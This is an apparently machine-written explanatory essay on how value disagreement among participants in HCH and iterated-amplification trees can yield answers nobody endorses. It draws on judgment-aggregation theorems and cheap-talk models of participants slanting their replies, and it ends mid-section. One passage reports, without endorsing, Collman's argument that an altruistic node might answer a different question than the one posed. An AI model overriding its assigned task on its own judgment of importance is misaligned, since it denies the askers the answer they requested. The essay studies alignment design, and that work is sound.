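# Value disagreement among participants in HCH and other recursive amplification systems

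## What is HCH, and where do its participants' values enter?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure for answering questions that are too hard for one person. A person receives a question and may put smaller questions to a machine, which answers each one exactly as that same person would with access to the same machine. In effect, the person consults a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that do what people want), published the definition in January 2016 and reposted it under his forum name as paulfchristiano (2018), *Humans Consulting HCH*.

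HCH can be pictured as a tree in which each node is a participant handling one question. The root is the node that receives the original question and gives the final answer, and the asker is the person or institution outside the tree who posed the question. HCH is the pure case of recursive amplification, a broader family of schemes that answer a question by passing sub-questions to people or models, which may pass on sub-questions of their own. The original form of HCH has only one person in it, so the question of whether participants want the same things hardly arises until someone tries to build a similar system.

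### What HCH is for

Christiano proposed HCH as the best way he then knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". A related essay of his on a reference site, Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, contains a more exact version. He imagines spending a few days on a question $Q$ with ordinary tools (programs, experiments, a friend to talk to) plus an oracle $J$ that immediately answers any other question. Write $R^J(Q)$ for the answer he ends up with. Then $J$ captures his considered judgment if, for every question,

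$$J(Q) = R^J(Q),$$

so that a few more days of thought with $J$ at hand would leave every answer where it was.

Chess shows why this might be powerful. To decide whether White wins from some position, the person lists White's moves and asks the oracle about each resulting position. The person can recognize checkmate without the oracle, and if those answers are correct, so is every answer that depends on them. Most questions don't divide as cleanly, and their answers depend heavily on who divides them. Christiano concedes in the Arbital essay that a four-year-old with such an oracle would still have poor views on political economy.

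The equation always has at least one solution (if $J$ may answer at random), but it can have several, and some could be bad. One commenter on Christiano's repost suggested a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into repeating it. Christiano agreed that when questions can lead back to one another, the definition doesn't pick out a single answer, and that someone would have to exclude the bad ones. A tree of limited depth avoids this problem. The same commenter asked what a tree with 10 levels could do if each person had one day and 10 queries. Christiano replied "Depends on the human", and guessed that such a tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with some strengthening of the model. (The tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, which at one day each is three million years of work.) The commenter doubted this because one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

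Christiano hoped that workable approximations of HCH would stay in line with the person's enlightened judgment, at least when the person is "suitably prudent and wise". Even then he saw a tension, because a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect their interests. His condition concerns one person and doesn't cover the case where two prudent and wise people want different things.

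One reason so little has been written about that case may be how researchers use the concept of HCH. The essay *Epistemology of HCH* distinguishes three uses. Some people treat HCH as a philosophical abstraction of enlightened judgment, and only this use naturally raises the question of whether the human's values make the answers better or worse. Others treat it as an intermediate step towards a working system and assume that HCH is what they want. A third group studies it as a model of computation, in which the human is a black box with some convenient properties.

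### How training approaches the ideal

Nobody can run an infinite tree. Iterated amplification is a training method that approaches one by degrees. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it with a human expert H and a model X. Four processes run side by side:

1. H takes a question, puts a series of sub-questions to X, reads the replies and writes an answer.
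2. A second model learns to predict H's decisions in these sessions, meaning which sub-questions H asks and what H concludes.
3. The second model stands in for H and, together with X, answers many more questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, so that it learns to produce alone what the combination produced.

At first X answers at random, so it doesn't help H. But H can answer some easy questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those questions too, and the process repeats with harder ones. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an enormous team of copies of H would say. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, identifies HCH as the limit of this process when X learns by imitation, given infinite data, an infinitely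 large model and infinite training time. He adds that whether HCH is aligned probably depends heavily on which humans are in it.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-coded program as H. X learned all five, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers. This is decent evidence that the training can be stable, but it can't be evidence about values because the program had none.

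In the experiments, the program had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per puzzle, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more. If a human took ten minutes over each, 24,000 decompositions would take 4,000 hours, or two years of one person's full-time work. Anyone building such a system for messy questions will therefore have a strong reason to use more than one H.

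### A city's health budget

Take an invented case. A city asks how it should spend next year's fixed health budget. The participant at the root splits this into five sub-questions:

- Which illnesses and injuries do the most harm in the city, and to whom?
- What could the city pay for, and at what price?
- How much would each programme improve people's health?
- What could go wrong with each?
- How should the city weigh gains to different people, and gains now against gains later?

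Each of these goes to another participant, who splits it into five more, and so on until the tree has six levels below the root. One path down the tree might run from the health gains of all the programmes, to the gains from a programme that prevents falls among older residents, to the number of falls it would prevent, to the number of older residents who fall each year, to the number of ambulance calls for falls in the northern district, and finally to whether one ambulance record describes a fall.

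Counting the root, the tree has

$$1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3{,}125 + 15{,}625 = 19{,}531$$

nodes. Four-fifths of them sit on the bottom level. The participant at the root reads five replies and never sees the work of the other 19,525 nodes.

### Where values get in

Values matter beyond the last bullet above, because iterated amplification has no external measure of a good answer. Christiano and colleagues explain that the standard lies in how H combines the replies, and that combining them "usually involves both facts and value judgments". In their example, comparing two designs for a public transit system, somebody must decide how to compare different benefits and which risks are acceptable. They want X to learn both these judgments and competence from H.

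Values also enter through the choice of sub-questions, before anyone combines the answers. In the transit tree, the participant at one node has to identify groups of users whom a design may serve badly. If a group doesn't occur to that participant, or doesn't seem worth a question, it is left out of the comparison. In the city tree, one participant might ask how far each programme would cut hospital admissions, while another might ask how far it would help people who never get to a hospital. Both questions are sensible, but they favour different programmes.

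Participants' values also affect what they leave out of their replies. A reply has to be much shorter than the work behind it, or the node above gains nothing by delegating. Suppose the participant on falls accurately reports the average benefit per resident but omits that nearly all of it goes to two wealthy districts. Someone who cares mainly about the total will think this is good editing, while someone who cares about the poorer districts will think the reply leaves out the main point. The participant one level up can't tell that anything is missing.

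Weighing the replies is the most visible of these choices. Suppose participants establish that the same money would prevent either 300 falls or 40 hospital stays for children with asthma. More research could describe both outcomes better, but a person eventually has to decide which matters more. Participants below the root can make such decisions too. One task three levels down in the transit tree is to evaluate "our intrinsic time preferences", but the task doesn't specify who "we" are. A participant who discounts benefits by 3 per cent a year, purely because they come later, counts a benefit twenty years away at 55 per cent of its value, while one who doesn't discount counts it in full. That difference alone could determine whether the money goes to a screening programme or another ambulance.

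A participant may also decide not to answer the question. *Epistemology of HCH* includes an argument by Joe Collman about debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Collman reasons that a judge who wants what is best for the world will really be judging which output would do the most good, and that when the stakes are high enough, this will outweigh the instruction to judge the question as posed. He also argues that the most valuable thing anyone could say is usually unrelated to that question. The essay applies this reasoning to HCH, without endorsing it, and suggests that an altruistic human might answer a more important question than the one they received. The argument looks weak for most nodes in the city tree, because someone who is sorting ambulance records seldom knows anything of great importance that the city doesn't. A participant at or near the root has more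 opportunity. They may think that the city ought to be asking about housing, and write an answer about that instead.

### Values, beliefs and skill

Participants can differ in ways that have nothing to do with what they want. If one thinks the falls programme would prevent 200 falls and another thinks 400, they have different beliefs, and better data should bring their estimates closer. If one of them counted the same ambulance calls twice, they differ in skill. Value disagreement is what would remain if both had the same information and skill. For example, they might agree on the estimates of 300 falls and 40 hospital stays and still want to fund different programmes.

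The distinction matters because HCH addresses limits of information and skill. Adding nodes provides more facts, more checking and more time to think, but it gives two people with settled but different aims no reason to converge. Some apparent disputes about values will dissolve once people have thought harder, and a believer in enlightened judgment will expect this to happen more often than a sceptic will. The categories also overlap in practice. A participant who cares a lot about older residents will probably look harder for evidence that falls are common, so a difference in values can appear in the tree as a difference in estimates of how common falls are.

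### Aims that people share and aims that only look alike

Values can be agent-neutral or agent-relative. Agent-neutral values give everyone who holds them the same aim. If two neighbours both want fewer children hit by cars on their street, one outcome satisfies both. Agent-relative values refer to the person who holds them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* gives the example of family: I am to care for mine and you for yours, so our aims differ even though we could state our principle in the same words.

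According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Derek Parfit introduced the terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative", and Thomas Nagel, who had earlier written of "objective" and "subjective" reasons, adopted them. Philosophers disagree about what the terms describe. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2009) points out in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy* that Nagel applies them to values, reasons and principles, while Parfit applies them to whole normative theories. In a tree of participants, the relevant things are the participants' aims, because these guide what each participant chooses to ask and leave out.

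Agent-relative values can be unselfish, as when a mother gives up a great deal to put her daughter first. Participants whose values are all agent-neutral can still disagree. For example, one who wants the greatest total health in the city and one who wants the smallest health gap between its districts will disagree about the falls programme.

### Who fills the nodes

How much of this can occur in a tree depends on who is in it. The original HCH copies one person into every node. Christiano and colleagues count the use of copies as an advantage over ordinary organisations, which have to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". They reason that each copy of X trains only to solve the problem in front of it. That is the aim of the training, but X learns from H's answers what solving the problem means, so the advantage holds only as far as H's preferences are consistent and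 H sticks to the problem. Copies of one person start with the same agent-neutral values, though these can drift apart if what the copies read on different branches changes their minds. Their agent-relative values favour different outcomes from the start, because a copy that wants credit wants it for itself and not for its neighbour. A tree whose nodes all agree can still disagree with the asker. If the copied person cares little about old age, so will all 19,531 nodes working on the city's question.

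A pool of different people can have every kind of disagreement at once. One branch of the city tree may discount future benefits while another doesn't, and the participant at the root may then add their results as though they were in the same unit. Training a model on the pool's answers doesn't remove the differences. The model may imitate one contributor on one question and another on the next, or its answers may reflect a mixture of values that none of them holds.

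A hired workforce with instructions and supervisors most resembles what a company or a government would set up. A manual can fix the discount rate and list the groups that every reply must mention, which leaves less for participants' own values to decide. But it can't foresee every question, so workers use their own judgment where the instructions run out. The arrangement also allows new disagreements between workers and the people who wrote the manual, between supervisors and workers, and between any of them and the city. Agent-relative aims are ordinary here, since workers want to be paid and to leave on time, and supervisors want their branches to look good. Some proposals try to avoid having participants with their own aims by amplifying an assistant that defers to the asker, rather than amplifying a person who has views about health budgets.

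## How can honest participants produce an answer that none of them would endorse?

Participants with different values can produce an answer that none of them would endorse, even when they are all honest and have no selfish aims. This happens because the tree combines replies to sub-questions, each of which usually covers only part of what a participant cares about. A participant can therefore answer a sub-question sincerely and still contribute to a conclusion they reject.

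Suppose the city's tree has to decide whether to fund the programme that prevents falls among older residents. The root decides that the city should fund the programme if it gives enough benefit for its cost (P) and shares that benefit fairly (Q). The three available participants, Ann, Ben and Cara, have read the same evidence and agree that the programme would prevent 300 falls, most of them in two wealthy districts. They disagree about how much benefit is enough and about what is fair.

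| | P: enough benefit? | Q: shared fairly? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | no | no |
| Ben | no | yes | no |
| Cara | yes | yes | yes |

The root gives P to Ann and Q to Ben. Ann says yes, because she thinks preventing 300 falls is worth the money. Ben says yes, because any older resident can join the programme and he asks nothing more of fairness. The root reads two yeses and funds the programme, although Ann and Ben would both have turned it down. (Ann could have stopped it by falsely saying no to P, but deliberate slanting is a separate problem.)

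If the root picks a participant at random for each sub-question, there are nine equally likely assignments. Four of them give a yes: Ann or Cara on P, with Ben or Cara on Q. If the root instead gives the whole question to one random participant, only Cara says yes, so the chance is 33 per cent. Dividing the question therefore raises the chance of a yes from 33 to 44 per cent, though no one has learned anything or changed their mind. If the root randomly assigns a different person to each part, the chance is 50 per cent.

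### The discursive dilemma

Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes an example from Kornhauser and Sager in which three judges decide a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. A majority therefore accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that the defendant is liable. The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on the premises, but not if it votes on the conclusion.

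Ann, Ben and Cara hold these views. Two of the three accept P, two accept Q, and two would refuse the money. The general version of this problem is the discursive dilemma, which Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, credits to Pettit. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or stay consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

With three conditions, the conclusion may have no supporters. List and Pettit imagine three workers, joint owners of a company, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet every condition has majority support. If a root gave each condition to a randomly chosen worker, it would get three yeses in 8 cases out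 of 27, even though every worker would answer no to the whole question.

The same arithmetic extends to longer lists. Suppose $k$ participants judge $k$ conditions and each rejects a different one. Everyone opposes the programme, but a tree that assigns the conditions at random approves it with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^k,$$

which is 25 per cent for two conditions, 33 per cent for five and close to 37 per cent for a long list. This is an awkward case that I would not expect to be typical of every question: if all the participants objected to the same condition, the tree would refuse every time.

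Rules that join conditions with "or" produce the opposite mistake. If either enough benefit or a fair distribution would justify the money, Ann and Ben both want the programme. A root that happens to give P to Ben and Q to Ann will get two noes and refuse to fund it.

### What List and Pettit proved

The dilemma isn't peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit consider any group of two or more people who judge a set of propositions that includes P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". They require the group's judgments to be complete (for every proposition, the group accepts it or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts). They then set three conditions on the procedure that turns individual judgments into group judgments:

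- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of individual views, provided that each person's own views are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if people exchange views with each other.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

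Their theorem is that no procedure meets all these requirements.

The example of Ann, Ben and Cara proves the result for three people. Two of them accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the negation of "P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity together mean that propositions with equal support get the same verdict, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the first two entail "P and Q", which contradicts the third. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", which entails the P it rejected. List and Pettit extend the proof to larger odd-numbered groups by adding people whose views cancel out. For even-numbered groups, a tie between "P and Q" and its negation is enough.

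List and Pettit wrote about courts, committees and political parties, so applying their theorem to HCH is an inference from their work. HCH as paulfchristiano originally defined it avoids the problem by giving up universal domain, since copies of one person with stable judgments can't hold the conflicting views that cause it. Copies whose judgments diverge on different branches could still behave like Ann and Ben.

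A tree with a mixed pool violates anonymity and systematicity. It violates anonymity because the answer changes from yes to no if Ann and Ben exchange views but keep their sub-questions. It violates systematicity because Ann alone settles P, Ben alone settles Q, and nobody's opinion on funding decides whether to fund. Drawing participants at random treats them equally before the draw, but the answer still depends on who was drawn.

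A large tree may also be inconsistent, for example if one branch discounts future benefits and another doesn't. The participant at the root can avoid contradictions only among the replies they read.

List and Pettit's theorem should not worry a designer much, because it requires systematicity, which they concede is demanding and which a tree gives up on purpose by treating premises differently from conclusions. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) proves a later theorem that is harder to dismiss because it requires neither anonymity nor systematicity. It shows that if at least two people each have the final say on at least one proposition, and the propositions are suitably connected, no procedure with universal domain can guarantee consistent judgments and also accept everything that the members unanimously accept.

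P, Q and "P and Q" are connected in the required sense, and different people in a tree routinely have the final say on P and Q, so some combination of views will make the tree override a unanimous group. Ann and Ben are such a group if nobody else is in the pool. With Cara present the rejection isn't unanimous, but if she were replaced by someone who says no to both parts, all three would oppose a programme that the tree would still fund. Replacing each participant with a panel doesn't solve this, since Dietrich and List prove the same result for separate subgroups that decide a proposition whenever their own members agree.

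They also note that the conflict disappears if at least one member adopts the others' judgments on the questions those others were assigned, because the combined answer is then always part of what that member believes. It makes sense for Ann to defer to Ben on the number of ambulance calls if he has counted them and she hasn't, but less sense for her to adopt his standard of fairness merely because the root sent him the question.

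### Who gets which question

A tree that sends each premise to a different person closely resembles the distributed premise-based procedure described in List's *Group knowledge and group rationality*. Specialists judge each premise, by majority vote if several are assigned to it, and the group derives its conclusion from their verdicts. List points out that the result can depend on who the specialists are and on which propositions the group treats as premises.

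The choice of premises can affect the answer as much as the choice of people. Suppose the root takes majority votes from Ann, Ben and Cara, so that no single participant decides anything. If it asks whether the benefit is enough and whether the distribution is fair, the majority says yes to both, and the root concludes that the city should fund the programme. If it asks whether the benefit is enough and whether the city should pay overall, the majority says yes to the first and no to the second, so the root infers that the distribution must be unfair. If it asks about fairness and the overall decision, it infers that the benefit must be too small. The participants hold the same opinions in all three cases, so whoever splits the question has some control over the answer, even if they split it in good faith.

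There is still a strong argument for dividing questions of fact. List considers people who judge independently and are right more often than not. As their number grows, a majority vote on each premise becomes almost certain to be right, and so does the conclusion drawn from those votes. Specialising can help further. If 50 people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging either of two premises correctly, splitting them into two groups of specialists makes the group more accurate if specialising raises that chance above about 64 per cent.

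On this view, an answer that nobody endorses can be an improvement. Suppose the three workers disagree only about facts, and each is mistaken about a different one. The majority is then right about every condition, and the unanimous vote against the guard is wrong. Much of the appeal of recursive amplification is that a tree can reach a correct answer in this way when none of its participants could have reached it alone.

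The argument doesn't carry over easily to values. Ben can have a 64 per cent chance of being right about fairness only if there is a standard of fairness to judge him by. Someone who believes in moral truths that careful people tend to find has such a standard, and might welcome the tree's yes. Someone who takes the city's own values as the standard can also judge Ben by them. But if Ann and Ben just have different settled standards, combining half of each doesn't correct an error in either. The result also isn't anyone's enlightened judgment, because no human holds it.

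Discussion might bring the participants closer together. List and Pettit show that majority votes stay consistent when an odd number of people can line up so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The group's judgments then match those of the person in the middle. Ann, Ben and Cara can't line up this way. Each of them would have to stand at one of the line's two ends, Ben because he alone rejects P, Ann because she alone rejects Q, and Cara because she alone accepts both.

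Even when participants can be ordered along a suitable line, a tree that asks one person per question can fail. In List and Pettit's example of five people, three accept P and reject Q, while the other two accept Q but not P. Majority voting gives a consistent answer. But a root that assigns P and Q to participants at random will get two yeses with probability $3/5 \times 2/5$, or 24 per cent, and conclude "P and Q", which all five reject. Discussion that produces this kind of order would help a tree only if several people also voted at each node.

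### Separating facts from values

Perhaps the root should instead have some branches estimate what each programme would do and others decide how much each outcome matters. This follows the usual model of rational choice, in which a person assigns probabilities and values to the possible outcomes of each option, then picks the option with the highest expected value.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, tried to extend the model to groups. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief that all its members share, and never chooses an option when another would be better by every member's standards. They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs, under which the group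 always adopts one particular member's probabilities, can satisfy these assumptions.

In an invented example, a city is considering home visits by nurses, and either older residents or young families will use most of them. Ann mainly wants to help young families but expects older residents to use the service. Ben mainly wants to help older residents but expects young families to use it. The table shows how each outcome scores relative to not offering the visits, which counts as zero.

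| | Chance that older residents take most visits | Value if they do | Value if families do | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | −1 | +3 | −0.6 |
| Ben | 10% | +3 | −1 | −0.6 |

Both would vote against the visits. Now let the root ask Ann what will happen and Ben how much it matters. Her 90 per cent combined with his values gives

$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 2.6,$$

so the root approves the scheme with apparent confidence. Asking Ben for the probabilities and Ann for the values also gives 2.6. Averaging both people's probabilities and both people's values gives +1. The only way to get the answer that both of them would give is to keep one person's beliefs together with the same person's values.

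Hylland and Zeckhauser's result applies fairly directly to an HCH tree, though they weren't writing about HCH. Separate branches for facts and values can't guarantee an acceptable answer, however careful each branch is. Putting one person in charge of all the facts isn't enough either, as the 2.6 from Ann's probabilities and Ben's values shows.

More recent work softens the result without removing this problem. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) finds that a group can meet the usual standards of rational choice, including rational updating on new evidence, if it combines values linearly and probabilities geometrically (by multiplying rather than adding). The paper requires only a minimal respect for unanimity. With equal weights, Dietrich's rule gives even odds and a value of +1 for the nurses' visits, so the group would still pay for something that both members oppose.

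In the nurses' case, Ann and Ben differ about facts as well as values. If they agreed on the odds, combining one person's probabilities with the other's values would reproduce the second person's decision, and the root couldn't approve a scheme that both rejected. This is a good reason to let participants share evidence, though a tree saves effort by not showing everyone everything. Sharing evidence would not help with the falls programme, because Ann and Ben already agree on its effects and both sub-questions depend on values.

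### Would a competent root notice?

In the falls case, intelligence alone isn't enough for the participant at the root to catch the mismatch. It sees a yes to P and a yes to Q, exactly as it would if Cara had answered both. When random assignment has produced two yeses, there is a 3 in 4 chance that at least one of the people who gave them would refuse the programme, and a 1 in 4 chance that everyone consulted would refuse it.

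The root could ask for reasons as well as a verdict. If Ann explains that 300 falls justify the price and Ben explains that open enrolment is all that fairness requires, the root can apply its own standards to both parts, and the final answer will at least reflect one person's values. List and Pettit describe a similar strategy, in which a group gives one member the authority to settle its judgments. Both strategies have the drawback that a different person in charge might give a different answer. Relying on reasons is also harder in a deeper tree. A participant five levels down may decide that only a "serious" fall counts, and the root will later read a number that doesn't show this choice was made.

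Replies that state their value assumptions would make such choices easier to find. Another option is to show each combined answer to the people who contributed to it and ask whether they accept it. In the city tree, each of the 19,530 participants below the root would get one extra question. This would roughly double the number of questions but not the amount of work, since participants could vote without starting new branches. Ann and Ben would both object, and the root would know that something was wrong. Objections would be less informative on a technical question, where a contributor who has seen only a fraction of the evidence might reject a sound conclusion.

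A trained model could make the mismatch harder to see. Suppose a model learns to give the most common answer in a pool of Ann, Ben and Cara. When the questions are put to it separately, its answers are yes to P, yes to Q and no to funding. Iterated amplification then trains the model on answers built by combining its replies, so its answer on funding changes to yes. From outside, this could look like the intended improvement, in which decomposition corrects a hasty judgment. The root could not ask Ann or Ben, because the model has replaced them.

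Ordinary AI development already loses information in this way. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) describes how developers combine people's labels by majority vote or averaging and often report the result with no trace of disagreement. Different teams, sometimes in different organisations, carry out successive stages, so those who handle a disagreement may have little view of how it affects the finished system. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend passing on people's justifications as well as their judgments. Their examples include hate speech labelling, not trees of sub-questions, but the loss is similar because a later reader can't recover several people's views from a single combined label.

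A root that discovers the disagreement still has to decide how to respond. It can follow the majorities on P and Q and fund the programme, or follow the majority on the whole question and refuse. It can also require more than a bare majority. List and Pettit show that with three propositions to settle, a threshold above two-thirds prevents the group from accepting contradictory ones. P, Q and the view that the city shouldn't fund the programme each have exactly two-thirds support, so the root would return no verdict. List and Pettit think that most groups couldn't get much done under such a rule. A tree may be better able to use it, because the asker can make the decision. The city might learn more from hearing that two of three participants accept each condition but only one would fund the programme than from a plain yes.

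## How much is lost when a participant wants a different outcome from the one who asked?

Ann thought the benefits of the falls programme were unfairly shared, and could have stopped it by claiming that they were too small. A participant who does this picks whichever reply will lead to the outcome she wants, instead of reporting her judgment. Economists call this kind of communication "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener can't verify. They have modelled how much information gets through when the two sides want different things. None of these models concerns HCH, so applying them to a tree of participants is an inference.

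### The cheap-talk model

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, consider an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In a tree, the sender is a participant who has worked on a sub-question, and the receiver is the parent, meaning the node that asked it. Suppose the parent must decide what share of a prevention fund should go to the falls programme. The participant has read the evidence and knows the share $\theta$ that would be best by the parent's standards. The parent knows only that $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The participant cares more about older residents than the parent does and would like the share to be $\theta + b$, where $b$ is the slant. If the parent picks a share $a$, the losses are

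$$\text{parent: } (a-\theta)^2, \qquad \text{participant: } (a-\theta-b)^2.$$

For now the parent wants exactly what the city wants, so $b$ is the participant's distance from both.

Let $b$ be 0.05, or five percentage points. If the parent believed every number, a participant who knew that the right share was 40 per cent would say 45. A parent who expected this would subtract five, so the participant would say 50, and so on. Exact numbers can't keep their meaning, but vaguer messages can. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course on game theory, derives what remains:

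1. In any equilibrium (where neither side can do better given how the other behaves), the messages divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals. The participant reveals which interval contains $\theta$ and nothing more.
2. The parent responds with the midpoint of that interval, which minimises the expected squared error.
3. At the boundary between two intervals, the participant must like both responses equally. Otherwise participants just to one side of it would send the other message.
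4. Applied to three boundaries in a row, this condition gives $\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$, so each interval is $4b$ longer than the one before.

The number of possible messages follows by addition. If there are $N$ intervals and the first has length $\ell$, their lengths add up to $N\ell + 2N(N-1)b$, which must equal 1. Since $\ell$ has to be positive, $N$ can be no larger than the largest whole number for which

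$$2N(N-1)b < 1.$$

With $b = 0.05$, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the limit. The boundaries fall at about 0.133 and 0.467. In effect the participant can say "low", "middle" or "high", and the parent responds with 7, 30 or 73 per cent. A participant who knows that the right share is 40 per cent wants 45. Because the messages are coarse, exaggerating would overshoot. Saying "high" gets 73, which is further from 45 than the 30 the participant gets by honestly saying "middle".

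The parent's expected loss is one-twelfth of the sum of the cubes of the interval lengths, or about 0.016. It would be 0.083 with no report and 0 with an honest one. The square root of the loss gives the parent's typical error, which is about 13 points with a slant of five points and 29 points with no report.

| Slant | Distinguishable messages | Parent's loss when acting on the report | Parent's loss if the participant decides |
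|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |

At a slant of 0.25 or more, the participant has only one message left, so sending it conveys no information. The third column gives the best equilibrium in each case, but there is always another in which the parent ignores the participant and the participant has no reason to be informative. Crawford and Sobel argued informally for expecting the most informative equilibrium, and according to Wolitzky, later work gives this some formal support.

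The last column shows the parent's loss if the participant chooses the share (allowing choices above 1, for simplicity). At a slant of 0.05, the parent loses less than a sixth as much by handing over the decision as by acting on the participant's report. The participant gains too, because they get exactly the share they want, $\theta + 0.05$, while under cheap talk their expected loss is 0.018. Wolitzky gives the best version of this rule for the parent, in which the participant may choose any share up to a cap. Here the cap would be 95 per cent and the parent's loss about 0.0023.

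The arrangement works only if the parent is bound by it. If the participant asks for 45 per cent, a parent who knows the participant's slant would rather spend 40, and a participant who foresees this won't ask for 45. In a tree, though, a parent who copies a reply into their own answer without adjusting it has in effect handed over the decision. So across a single level, a trusting parent can do much better than a suspicious one.

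### Questions that are harder to slant

Exact honesty fails in this model because the participant can always exaggerate by a little. Wolitzky considers a case where the truth can take only a few values, such as 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent. A participant with a slant of about 19 points still can't be trusted, because reporting 0 as 25 brings the outcome within about 6 points of what they want. But with a slant of 12.5 points or less, even the smallest lie would overshoot too far to be worth telling, so all four answers would be honest.

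How well a yes-or-no question restrains a participant depends on how far the answer moves the decision. The participant who decides whether one ambulance record describes a fall can shift the final share by only a tiny amount, so a false "yes" never moves it further than they want. Splitting a question very finely into yes-or-no questions can therefore remove the restraint that coarse answers provide, at least for a participant who knows which way to push the result.

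Comparisons may be easier to trust than amounts. Wolitzky presents an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale whatever the goods are worth, so the buyer learns little from praise for either one. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, which benefits both of them. A participant who just wants the city to fund something from their branch might similarly give an honest ranking of two programmes. This depends on the participant not caring which programme wins, because even a slight preference could decide the report.

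### What intermediaries change

In the city tree, a reply from the bottom level passes through five more participants before it reaches the root. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies chains of this kind, in which everyone cares about the final decision and may distort what they pass on. When nobody randomises, intermediaries can't convey more than the first participant could have told the root directly, their order makes no difference, and a larger slant in any of them never lets more information through.

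In the three-message case, an intermediary who hears "low" expects the right share to be about 7 per cent. Changing the message to "middle" would raise the root's response to 30 per cent. The halfway point is about 18 per cent, so the intermediary will pass on "low" unless they want to add more than roughly 11.7 points. Six participants with slants of 0.05 can therefore pass on all three messages unchanged, and the loss stays at 0.016 however long the chain is.

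A single intermediary with a slant of 0.15 would spoil this by changing every "low" to "middle". Two messages could still get through, with a boundary at 0.4 and a loss of about 0.023, but an intermediary with a slant above 0.25 would block those too. The most slanted person on a path limits what the whole path can convey, so the average slant in a pool is a poor guide to how much a tree will convey. If one participant in ten had a slant above 0.25, about 47 per cent of six-person paths would include at least one such person.

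*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) finds a similar bottleneck in a different model, where members of a chain can conceal some or all of what they receive. If the person at the top has only two options, a few pivotal intermediaries determine how much information reaches that person, however many others there are. A designer might also change who reports to whom. *Designing Communication Hierarchies* (Migrow, 2018) concludes that a manager who wants employees' information should put people with similar slants in the same group. Anyone trying this with a mixed pool would first need to learn the participants' slants.

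Intermediaries can help when they sometimes randomise. Suppose a participant has a slant of 0.30, which is too large for any direct message to be informative, and reports through someone who leans the other way by 0.10. The formulas in Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada's *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) allow this equilibrium. The participant reports whether $\theta$ is above or below 0.2. The intermediary always passes on "low", but changes "high" to "low" three times in eight. The root then chooses a share of 40 per cent after "low" and 60 per cent after "high". Because "low" no longer leads to a very small share, the participant is willing to say it when it is true. The root's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.073.

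Few people would randomise so precisely, but they may not have to. Ambrus and colleagues show that slight uncertainty about the intermediary's slant can have the same effect, because some types of intermediary pass on the message and others change it. Ivanov (2010) proves in *Communication via a strategic mediator* that for any slant, some self-interested mediator serves the receiver as well as the best neutral one could.

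But the benefit can be small. Wolitzky gives an example from later work by Krishna and Morgan in which a participant with a slant of 0.10 first says whether $\theta$ is below 0.2. If it isn't, a lottery decides whether the participant may say more. This procedure does as well as the best neutral mediator could at that slant, but by direct calculation it lowers the parent's loss only from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

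### When several participants know the answer

A parent may not learn everything that two informed participants know, even by using each to check the other. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) analyse a decision-maker who hears from two experts in turn, with the second listening to the first. Both experts know $\theta$ perfectly, but in no equilibrium do they always reveal it.

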